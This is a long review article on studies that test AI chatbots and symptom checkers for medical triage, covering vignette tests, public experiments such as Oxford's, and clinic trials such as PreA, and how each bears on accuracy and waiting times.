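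The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed its "Help is available" banner, which links to a US crisis line, when a user described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes (seven scenarios in two versions each). In one scenario, where the person had thought of a method of suicide, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the message also included normal laboratory results.

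In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that they are inconsistent is much stronger than the evidence that they are inverted. An alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people who had a suicide method in mind and in 23 of 96 responses to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method, and each total comes from a single scenario. Even if the alerts are not inverted, it is a serious fault that they disappear when someone adds a normal blood test.

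### The dispute over the forced answer

The prompt in this test required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to end with one letter, A to D, even if it would normally ask a clarifying question. One referee said that real patients do not write like this and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the scoring reproducible, and they acknowledged the limitation in the paper. They also argued that the tidy, complete cases provided best-case conditions, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with real users.

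Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the test format affected accuracy. They had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they used other models. In their first study, five models answered 17 newly written scenarios. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher when the models read patient-style messages and answered freely than when they followed the exam-style instructions.

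In one asthma case, three models' recommendations depended on the answer format. When they had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care, the correct answer, in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats.

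An early version of the paper, posted in March 2026, relied on this study alone and concluded that the format, not the models, caused the failures. The researchers backed away from that conclusion because of the second study, in which they gave the 60 original vignettes to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four formats. A physician checked that the patient-style rewrites kept the facts and urgency of the originals.

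| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, 4 emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free answers scored worse this time, and much worse on the emergencies. Two LLMs converted each free answer into a letter, and every emergency they scored as under-triaged received a C, "within 24–48 hours". A typical answer to the symptoms-only version of the diabetes case told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level between "now" and "24–48 hours", so the LLMs converted "today" to C.

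About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reasonably say that a test with one message scores the start of a conversation as though it were the end. But real users read free text, so scores based on letter choices are not obviously closer to the truth. A conditional plan that relies on a ketone reading protects a patient who owns a meter and uses it, but nobody in either study had to carry out such a plan.

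Part of the original finding still holds. With the original wording, all six models sent the asthma patient with worrying blood results to the emergency department in every run, while ChatGPT Health had done so in only 3 of 16. The format was the same, so it cannot fully explain the difference, and the product tested in January was probably worse at this case. The finding for the symptoms-only asthma case is more doubtful. Most models under-triaged it in every format, but the physician who audited the replies thought a C was defensible. That physician co-wrote the paper, and the physicians who had chosen D co-wrote the original study.

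The critique also contains evidence that a relative's reassurance can make a model less likely to recommend emergency care in a clear emergency. Given the original symptoms-only diabetes case, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 8 of 8 attempts without the reassuring remark and in 1 of 8 with it. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 16 attempts. The effect on Claude was much larger than any that Ramaswamy and colleagues found in clear cases, but it was seen in only one model and one case.

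The 52% figure comes from tests of one product on two illnesses in one week, and changing the answer format can move the equivalent figure for other models from 17% to 50%. It therefore cannot be treated as a general failure rate for AI triage. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test the suicide banner, so their work does not change the findings on it.

An OpenAI spokesperson also objected that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, OPB reported. In June, OpenAI announced in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone might need urgent care. Physicians in the company's evaluation found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in its answers than in answers written by older models or other physicians. In July, OpenAI added that every GPT-5.6 model outscored GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, its test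 of difficult health tasks. Both evaluations cover many qualities of an answer, including clarity and completeness, so a reader cannot work out rates of under-triage from their results.

### Real cases that telephone triage got wrong

Researchers can base test cases on real mistakes instead of inventing them. Swedish healthcare providers must report events that seriously harmed a patient or could have done so, and the reports are public. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) collected 146 reports from 2010 to 2021 of faulty health advice, most of it given by telephone. They turned 69 of the reports into vignettes. Seven physicians then played the patients and entered each case into a rule-based symptom checker that most Swedish regions use.

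After exclusions, 390 attempts on 64 cases remained. The software gave the correct urgency in 91% of them, and the correct urgency or a higher one in 94%. For cases needing immediate assessment, it was right 96% of the time. The original triage had gone wrong in these cases, so the result suggests that the software could have prevented some harm.

These results do not show that the software is safer than a nurse. Every case was in the sample because human triage had failed, so a nurse's score on it would be close to zero. The sample left out the many calls that nurses handled correctly, some of which the software might have got wrong. The researchers also excluded extremely atypical cases and those with too little information to triage.

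The scoring also favoured the software, because the software's rules come from Sweden's national triage guidelines and the researchers used the same guidelines to set the right answers. A high score therefore shows mainly that the company had accurately turned the guidelines into software. The research team included staff of Platform24, a digital healthcare company.

Of the 25 under-triaged attempts, 14 came from two identical cases of children who were very thirsty or urinating a lot, which can be signs of new diabetes. The guidelines call for assessment within a few hours, but the designers had deliberately relaxed this to 24 hours for children without other warning signs, such as vomiting or confusion. The other 11 came from two cases in which gaps in the medical content kept the software from asking a necessary question. Developers can find and repair faults like these in rule-based software,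 which is much harder with an LLM that answers the same case differently on different days.

### Newer models and longer conversations

*Evaluating the Safety of Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Triage Systems*, by Margolis, Schriger and Ioannides of the University of California, Los Angeles, describes TriageBench, a test in which each system could ask clarifying questions in a simulated conversation of up to ten turns with a patient. The researchers wrote 60 new cases, divided equally among emergencies, problems that need a clinician and problems that can be managed at home. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 directly, along with the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and Doctronic, a commercial triage tool.

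No system under-triaged an emergency, which is encouraging, but each was tested on only 20. A tool that missed one emergency in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. Doctronic recommended home care for 4 of the 20 patients who needed a clinician, Claude Opus 4.7 for 3 and ChatGPT for 1. Consumer Gemini unnecessarily escalated 8 of 19 home-care cases. Overall accuracy ranged from 86.7% for consumer Gemini to 98.3% for GPT-5.4. Doctronic made its mistakes despite asking a median of 18 questions per case, twice as many as the consumer chatbots, so asking more questions did not guarantee a better result.

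Hua and colleagues tested whether models ask for more information when a patient has given too little. They built 500 cases from existing medical dialogues and consultations and revealed the patient's information in up to three stages. The right response at each stage was one of four options, which were to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. The right response to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" is to ask for more information. ChatGPT-5.5 told the user to lie down, listed reasons to call an ambulance, and put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person might not read them.

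When the right response was to ask a further question, the 11 models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away, which they did in 42% of these cases when given the instruction. Some patients who followed this advice would book GP appointments that one more question might have shown to be unnecessary.

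The same instruction made both models more cautious. With it, each missed three fewer urgent cases but made 17 more premature or unnecessary recommendations to seek care. GPT-5.5's missed urgent cases fell from 8 to 5 out of 51, and its premature or unnecessary recommendations rose from 53 to 70 out of 123. For Claude Opus 4.7, missed urgent cases fell from 10 to 7 and premature or unnecessary recommendations rose from 42 to 59. One sentence in a prompt can change how often a chatbot makes each kind of error, and users would have no way of knowing that a company had added it.

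These miss rates look much worse than those in TriageBench, partly because "urgent" here includes same-day care and many cases are incomplete by design. The reference answers are also weaker. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and classified the models' replies, and a doctoral student in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the disputed cases. A length limit may also have cut short 14% of the replies written without the instruction, some before the main recommendation.

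Tests on psychiatric cases also found few missed emergencies and many false alarms. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 112 cases to 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified severe deterioration but treated the absence of active suicidal intent or violence as a reason to wait. Of the 786 wrong answers, 97% were too urgent.

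The chatbots rated their confidence "high" for all 23 emergencies they missed, so these ratings did not help identify the mistakes. Newer models were not reliably safer. In four comparisons of an older and a newer model from the same family, the change in the share of emergencies recognised ranged from −3.6 to +7.1 percentage points.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models named in any of these tests, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 by July, so the exact scores are out of date. Newer models may still recommend care before asking enough questions, since tested models from several companies did so, but only a new test could confirm that.

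### What a written case leaves out

The cases contain far more usable information than most patients provide. In the psychiatric test, an LLM was told to include every fact needed for the right answer when it wrote the patient's message, and the median message was 564 words long, whereas someone in a crisis might type ten. Even with the facts in front of them, the Swedish physicians entered symptoms that did not match the case in 58 of 448 attempts (13%), which Ilicki and colleagues excluded from the main result. A frightened patient with no medical training would probably make more of these errors, and in real use they could not be excluded.

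Clinicians are also poor substitutes for patients in judging how well a tool communicates. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), clinicians and non-clinicians rated how two LLM-based emergency triage tools communicated with patients. The two groups' ratings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.13 for one tool and −0.12 for the other. An answer that a doctor finds clear may not be clear to a patient. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test for these tools is triage in practice.

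Vignette scores are an even weaker guide to waiting times. Researchers choose the mix of cases in a test, and it may differ from the mix of patients who use a service. Consumer Gemini scored 86.7% in TriageBench, where a third of the cases suited home care. If 80 of every 100 real users had complaints of that kind and the app's error rate for each kind of case stayed the same, it would send about 34 of them to a professional unnecessarily, and its accuracy would fall to about 66%.

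Even those 34 people would not necessarily lengthen a queue. The patient in a vignette has no plans before asking the chatbot and does nothing afterwards, so these tests cannot measure diversion or induced demand.

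## Experiments with members of the public acting out cases

In these experiments, a member of the public reads a case, imagines having the symptoms, consults a chatbot and then decides where to seek care. The participant chooses which facts to type, whereas in a vignette test the software receives the whole case. The participant also chooses which parts of the reply to act on. Either choice can lead to a bad decision, even when the software would have answered the full case correctly. The chatbot can ask questions too, which the prompt in the January test of ChatGPT Health ruled out. Each case still has an agreed right answer, and no patient is at risk because nobody is ill.

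### The Oxford experiment

Researchers at the University of Oxford ran the main experiment of this kind between August and October 2024, with 1,298 UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they all agreed on what the patient should do: self-care, book a routine GP appointment, seek urgent primary care, go to the emergency department or call an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday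 night. The text also includes his engineering degree and medical history, because participants had to work out which details mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 answers. An answer consisted of a disposition and the medical conditions the participant based it on. The researchers counted the conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

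Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose dispositions about equally well. Across all four groups, participants chose the right disposition in 43.0% of cases.

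The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is for diagnosis. The gap for triage is much smaller, partly because the models were not very good at triage on their own. Someone who told the average model everything and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong disposition more than four times in ten. The scoring may also have widened the diagnosis gap, because an answer counted as correct if any condition listed was a match. This favoured longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

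All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were, so much of the under-triage would have happened without a chatbot. GPT-4o users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group did. If one answer were picked at random from each group, the GPT-4o user's would be the more urgent about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Bean and colleagues did not consider this significant, but they recommended watching for such a shift in case chatbots send health services more people than they can handle.

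### Where the information went missing

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned, which shows roughly where the right answer disappeared.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
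| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, about 29 percentage points were lost before the model's replies reached the user and at least 31 afterwards. The split was similarly even for Llama 3, but with Command R+ most of the loss came after the replies. A chatbot better at getting information from users would therefore solve at most half the problem.

To see how the first loss happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One person given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which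 steered the model towards a narrow answer.

The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, the model wrote mostly about a minor phrase in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation with a participant living in the UK, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and also Australia's emergency number.

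The student with the headache had bleeding around the brain and needed emergency care. Two users each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent replies to similar messages, but only one user said that the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of this kind of bleeding. The other had read the same detail in the scenario but left it out. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, because those three symptoms can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list. Asking how the headache began would have brought out the missing detail.

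The second loss happened when users read the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Two users seem to have relied on the chatbot's manner, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some users did notice mistakes. In a kidney-stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, and the user steered the conversation back to the right answer.

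### When people only have to read the advice

In an earlier German experiment, reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 people to each judge one of 27 cases before and after seeing advice about it. The cases came from descriptions that patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Half the participants saw a results screen from Ada, the commercial symptom checker, and half saw a reply from ChatGPT. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave any out.

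Ada's advice raised the share of correct decisions from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT's advice made no difference (54.8% before and 54.2% after). In cases that suited self-care, the share of participants' decisions that were correct rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada's advice but fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT's. Decisions about emergencies improved with both tools, but there were too few emergencies for the improvement to be statistically significant.

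Most people kept their original decision. After seeing ChatGPT's advice, 13% switched to more urgent care and 4% to less urgent care. After seeing Ada's advice, 11% switched to more urgent care and 16% to less urgent care. If people behaved this way in real life, ChatGPT would increase demand and Ada would slightly reduce it. Both groups saw advice, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have changed their decision just from being asked twice.

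Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people as they used the tools. One participant was fairly sure that a problem was not urgent, but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first, and chose more urgent care. Others felt overwhelmed by the information and decided to see a doctor quickly. In this way, a chatbot could increase demand for care without recommending an unnecessary visit.

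The German participants tended to overrate the urgency of minor problems, whereas the British participants tended to underrate urgency overall. The two experiments used different scenarios and answer scales, which could explain the contrast, so neither experiment shows whether the public as a whole is too cautious or not cautious enough.

### Why exams and simulated patients gave the wrong picture

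Bean and colleagues checked whether testing the models alone would have predicted their results. They took 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with how well people did when using it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about an illness, but fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer for the matching scenario.

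Medical licensing questions give a model the facts that the question writer considers important, in medical language, so they don't test how well it copes with the way patients communicate. A GP on the Oxford team, writing in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, points out that patients describe symptoms vaguely, misunderstand explanations and ask questions in an unpredictable order.

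The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, instructing it to use everyday language and behave as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients chose the right disposition in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. They were also too consistent to represent real people, who disagreed when given the same scenario. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

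The simulation was also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. For dispositions, scenarios that were 10 percentage points easier for simulated patients were only 2 to 3 points easier for people. For conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on ten scenarios per model, but they are a reason for caution about TriageBench, which also used simulated patients.

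### Objections to the Oxford result

The most obvious objection is that GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were already well behind the best models when the paper appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether their users would. Their data give this doubt some support, since Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions on its own, yet its users did no better than the control group. But the models alone got 44% of dispositions wrong, so a model that gave better triage advice could help the users who follow it.

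Another objection is that the participants were not ill. A person with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and can answer questions that no scenario covers. Someone paid £2.25 to imagine the pain has less reason to be thorough. But real patients may be frightened or confused, and they don't have a clear written account of their symptoms to copy from, so the results could be biased in either direction.

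The control group could search the web. For a health service this is the right comparison, because people already have the web and the NHS website, though critics can also say it was unfair to the chatbots. The result would be less relevant in a country without a trusted public source of health advice. The comparison is also becoming harder to repeat, because search engines now often put an AI-written answer above the links. Bean and colleagues note that these answers were in limited use when they collected their data.

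With only 600 answers per group, the study could also easily have missed a real difference of four or five percentage points in how often participants chose the right disposition. A difference of that size could matter a great deal to a nearly full clinic.

### Chatbots that ask more questions

Several later studies tested newer models or chatbots that interview the user. Google researchers built a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for details before answering. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with it and with the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation. In earlier research interviews, people had valued such questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns, so a longer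 conversation does not necessarily put users off. The researchers did not measure whether the advice was correct.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger Google study, did measure accuracy. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either covering the standard topics of a medical history or choosing their own questions. An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a health professional.

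All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The two that covered the standard topics were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore come simply from asking questions, which rule-based symptom checkers have always done.

This is good evidence that interviewing reduces the first loss. Breda and colleagues compare their results with the Oxford figure of 34.5%, which counts what users wrote down at the end. A closer comparison is the 66 to 73% of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, though it is still rough because the cases and scoring differed. Breda and colleagues did not score what users concluded or where they decided to seek care, so their results don't measure the second loss.

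Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a diagnosis. People who stayed at home after reading the chatbot's suggestions have no diagnosis to compare, so the comparison leaves out the people whom false reassurance would harm. Some users had already seen a professional and may have told the chatbot what they had learned, which would make it look more accurate.

Current chatbots do not necessarily interview people this way. The models that Hua and colleagues tested seldom asked a follow-up question when one was needed. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that developers should test this first exchange separately, instead of inferring its quality from diagnostic accuracy.

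A completed Chinese trial comes closer to repeating the Oxford design with newer models. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 cases and chose a level of care. They then consulted either the Chinese LLM DeepSeek or a search engine, and chose again. The registration gives only the design. The researchers excluded participants who finished in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group, but under three minutes in the search group. A better result with DeepSeek could come partly from removing more of its hasty participants.

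## Trials in which a chatbot does part of the clinic's work

Participants in the Oxford experiment only imagined being ill. Other researchers have put chatbots into working clinics, where they question people who already have an appointment or have come to the reception desk, and staff use the answers. These chatbots mostly aren't used to decide whether someone needs care, but they can still shorten a queue by making each visit quicker or removing a step. They can also cause harm, for example by giving a hurried doctor a wrong history.

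### Earlier trials: tests before the visit and help at reception

The trial that measured queueing most directly predates the current chatbots. In a busy children's hospital, a family may queue to see a doctor, go for a blood test, and then return to the doctor with the result. Shanghai Children's Medical Center tested a program called Smart-doctor that ordered tests before the consultation, so that the doctor could see the child and the results together. The randomised trial, published in 2022, enrolled 740 patients, of whom 114 withdrew. The median queueing time was about 9 minutes with the program and 22 without it, and the median length of the whole visit was about 40 minutes with the program and 110 without it.

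Much of this gain probably came from removing a step, and a nurse with a checklist might have removed it too. The trial measured times and satisfaction, not how many of the tests a doctor would have considered unnecessary. If every family used such a program, unnecessary tests could also lengthen the queue at the laboratory.

*Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* describes a 2024 randomised trial of an LLM at a Chinese hospital's reception desk, with 2,164 participants. The chatbot helped nurses answer patients' questions, and the nurses took over when it was uncertain. Patients rated their satisfaction at 3.91 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for nurses working alone. Repeated questions and answers fell from 14.4% to 3.2%. This could make the desk's queue move faster, but the trial's main outcome was satisfaction.

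### PreA takes a history before the specialist does

Many Chinese patients go straight to a hospital specialist without seeing a GP first, so the specialist has no referral letter. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested PreA (short for "pre-assessment"), a chatbot that writes such a letter. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

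The patient, or a relative, speaks or types to PreA on a phone. It asks about symptoms, medical history and family illnesses, with a target of eight to ten turns. It then proposes one to three possible diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, and writes a report for the specialist. The report contains the history, the possible diagnoses, suggested tests and treatments, and a short summary. The specialist reads it on the patient's phone just before the consultation. The researchers kept the report off the hospital's computers so that doctors could not paste it into their notes.

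Patients, nurses and doctors from 11 provinces helped to design PreA. The researchers also trained a version on recordings of local consultations, but it reproduced the doctors' shortcuts. In a simulation with 300 virtual patients, this version failed to give a diagnosis in 30% of cases and to suggest needed tests in 39%. The researchers therefore used the version without this training.

The trial ran from February to April 2025 at two teaching hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists from 24 disciplines. The researchers randomly assigned 2,138 patients and relatives to use PreA alone, use it with help from a medical assistant, or go to the consultation without it. They analysed 2,069, excluding 69 who withdrew or were removed after randomisation.

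| Average minutes | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's time on the chatbot | 3.51 | 3.48 | – |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 3.17 | 4.41 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used PreA alone than for those who did not use it (95% confidence interval 22.7% to 34.8%). The reduction was similar across age, income and education levels. Staff help made no detectable difference to the length of the consultation or to patients' and doctors' ratings, and Tao and colleagues concluded that PreA could work without it. This seems reasonable for people like those in the trial, but participants had to be able to communicate by phone and agree to take part, so those most likely to need help may not have been included.

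It is unclear which part of the report saved the time. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted history-taking, points out that the reports in the trial included suggested diagnoses and tests as well as a history. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful, 63 named the suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features and 56 named the history. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from the suggestions, the part of the report that could do the most harm if wrong.

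### What the shorter consultation could do for the queue

A doctor spent 3.39 minutes on a patient who had used PreA, including time spent reading the report, and 4.48 minutes on one who had not, a saving of 1.09 minutes, or 24%. If every patient used PreA and nothing else limited the doctor, about 32% more patients would fit into the same consulting time. If the number of patients stayed the same, the queueing formula predicts that waiting times at a nearly full clinic would fall by a much larger percentage.

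To see whether doctors saw more patients, Tao and colleagues compared participating doctors with similar colleagues outside the trial. The participating doctors saw 28.54 patients per shift and the others 24.76, a difference of 15.3% (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 27.2%). This comparison was not randomised, unlike the result for consultation length, so doctors who agreed to join the trial may already have been quicker or busier.

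Judging by the trial's other figures, PreA does not seem to explain the whole difference. It was used by 1,380 patients, or about 12 per specialist. At 1.09 minutes per patient, each specialist saved less than 14 minutes in total, enough for three more consultations. The participating doctors saw almost four more patients per shift, so the saving would fall slightly short even if all of a doctor's PreA patients had come in a single shift and the doctor had spent every saved minute on other patients. If the PreA patients were spread over several shifts, most of the difference must have had another cause or been due to chance.

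Consultations also took up only part of the working day. About 25 patients at 4.48 minutes each take less than two hours, which is presumably shorter than a hospital shift. Doctors may have spent the rest of the shift writing notes or waiting for patients to return with test results, and shorter consultations wouldn't necessarily speed up either.

Patients of participating doctors waited 33.54 minutes on average, and patients of the comparison doctors waited 34.65, which is not a significant difference. Tao and colleagues described the waits as similar even though the participating doctors saw more patients. However, they used a different set of comparison doctors for this analysis, chosen partly because those doctors saw similar numbers of patients per shift, so the result doesn't show that a doctor using PreA could see more patients without making them wait longer.

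Randomising individual patients could not have shown how PreA affects waiting times, because patients from all three groups waited for the same doctors. When PreA shortened one person's consultation, the next person went in sooner, whichever group that person was in. A trial would have to randomise doctors, shifts or whole clinics instead.

### Work moved from the doctor to the patient

The 28.7% reduction excludes the time patients spent answering PreA's questions. Patients who used PreA alone spent 3.51 minutes with the chatbot and 3.14 minutes with the doctor, a total of 6.65 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who did not use it.

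In a commentary on the trial, Sanjay Basu, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that the saving was partly a shift of effort onto patients (Basu, 2026, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*). Chatbots like PreA are most attractive where doctors are scarcest, so poorer patients may have to do more of this work. Basu warned that they could end up dealing mainly with an algorithm while richer patients still saw a doctor.

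In this trial, the extra effort was probably a small burden on patients, because the researchers recruited people in waiting rooms, where the average wait was more than half an hour and most had little else to do. The trade-off would be worse for someone who had to complete the interview at home or during a break at work, or who typed slowly. More than a fifth of the participants were relatives or other carers, so people who were not ill also did some of the work.

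A shorter visit isn't necessarily better, especially when the usual visit lasts less than five minutes. Patients who had already given a history could have used the spare minute to ask about treatment, but the visits mostly ended earlier. Patients did not seem to feel rushed. Those who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 without it, and rated their doctors as more attentive.

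### Unblinded ratings and missing safety outcomes

The trial had three main outcomes, and Basu considered consultation length the most reliable because it came from electronic records. The other two were ratings by people who knew whether the patient had used PreA. Patients may have given higher ratings because they had received something new. Specialists did not know whether staff had helped a patient, but they could easily tell a PreA report from the comparison report, which contained only the patient's age and sex.

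That bare report probably explains much of the largest improvement in the trial, since nearly any organised history would beat a report without one. Specialists rated PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the reports without it. Tao and colleagues described this as a 113.1% increase. Basu called that figure inflated and preferred to describe the difference as about two points on a five-point scale. The comparison represents usual care at these hospitals, but it is weak evidence of what PreA would add in a country where patients bring a GP's letter.

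Tao and colleagues acknowledged that patients knew which group they were in, but gave three reasons why this should not matter much: the ratings agreed with the objective measurements, doctors' notes did not differ between groups, and consultations without PreA were about as long as usual. The third reason makes it less likely that doctors slowed down for the comparison patients. Patients could still have given higher ratings because PreA was new, and doctors could still have hurried through visits they knew PreA had prepared.

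Basu's most serious criticism was that the trial did not measure safety or diagnostic accuracy. The researchers did not check diagnoses against a reliable standard or count repeat visits, delayed diagnoses or injuries. As indirect evidence that doctors were not simply adopting PreA's suggestions, they reported that a computer model given the doctors' notes could not reliably identify which patients had used PreA. Basu replied that this was weaker evidence than observing when doctors accepted, changed or rejected a suggestion. If a doctor wrongly accepted PreA's diagnosis in one case out of 50, the notes as a whole would look much the same.

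The researchers also compared PreA's reports with the notes that doctors wrote afterwards. They disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on whether histories, diagnoses or tests were compared, but roughly a quarter or more of the cases had no doctor's note to compare. Experts rated PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the doctors' at 2.49. These averages included the blank notes, so they may understate the doctors' accuracy, since a doctor can make the right diagnosis without writing it down.

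### A chatbot designed with its users

Some of the same researchers published a second trial on the same day as the PreA results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested P&P Care, a chatbot for people in places with few doctors. Patients, carers and health workers helped to design it, and they and the researchers acted out each other's roles. In an early pilot, poor connections meant that only 4 of 10 users in mountainous areas could complete a consultation, so the developers added features such as offline storage.

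The trial's analysis included 2,113 people from 11 provinces, all of whom used the chatbot. The researchers randomised only whether people first received short lessons on starting a conversation, managing its length and ending it. Evaluators who read the conversations scored people's understanding of their health needs at an average of 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without them. People's ratings of their own understanding hardly differed (3.79 and 3.72), so those without lessons didn't realise they understood less.

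Lessons might therefore make patients less likely to leave out information the model needs, which was one of the failures in the Oxford experiment. But patients have to take the lessons and then hold longer conversations, averaging about 1,500 Chinese words instead of 1,200.

The trial cannot show whether using P&P Care is better than seeing a doctor, because it had no group receiving usual care. Li and colleagues said this was because there were too few doctors and many did not want to be recorded. Instead, they collected 110 recorded visits to local clinics and 110 conversations from a telemedicine website, all with different patients. Evaluators rated the chatbot's diagnoses at 4.13 out of 5 for people who had taken the lessons, compared with 2.86 for the clinics and 2.30 for telemedicine. Judging care from transcripts favours a chatbot that explains everything in writing. The clinicians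 examined the patient in 39% of the recorded visits, and a transcript captures little of what a doctor learns by listening to a patient's chest.

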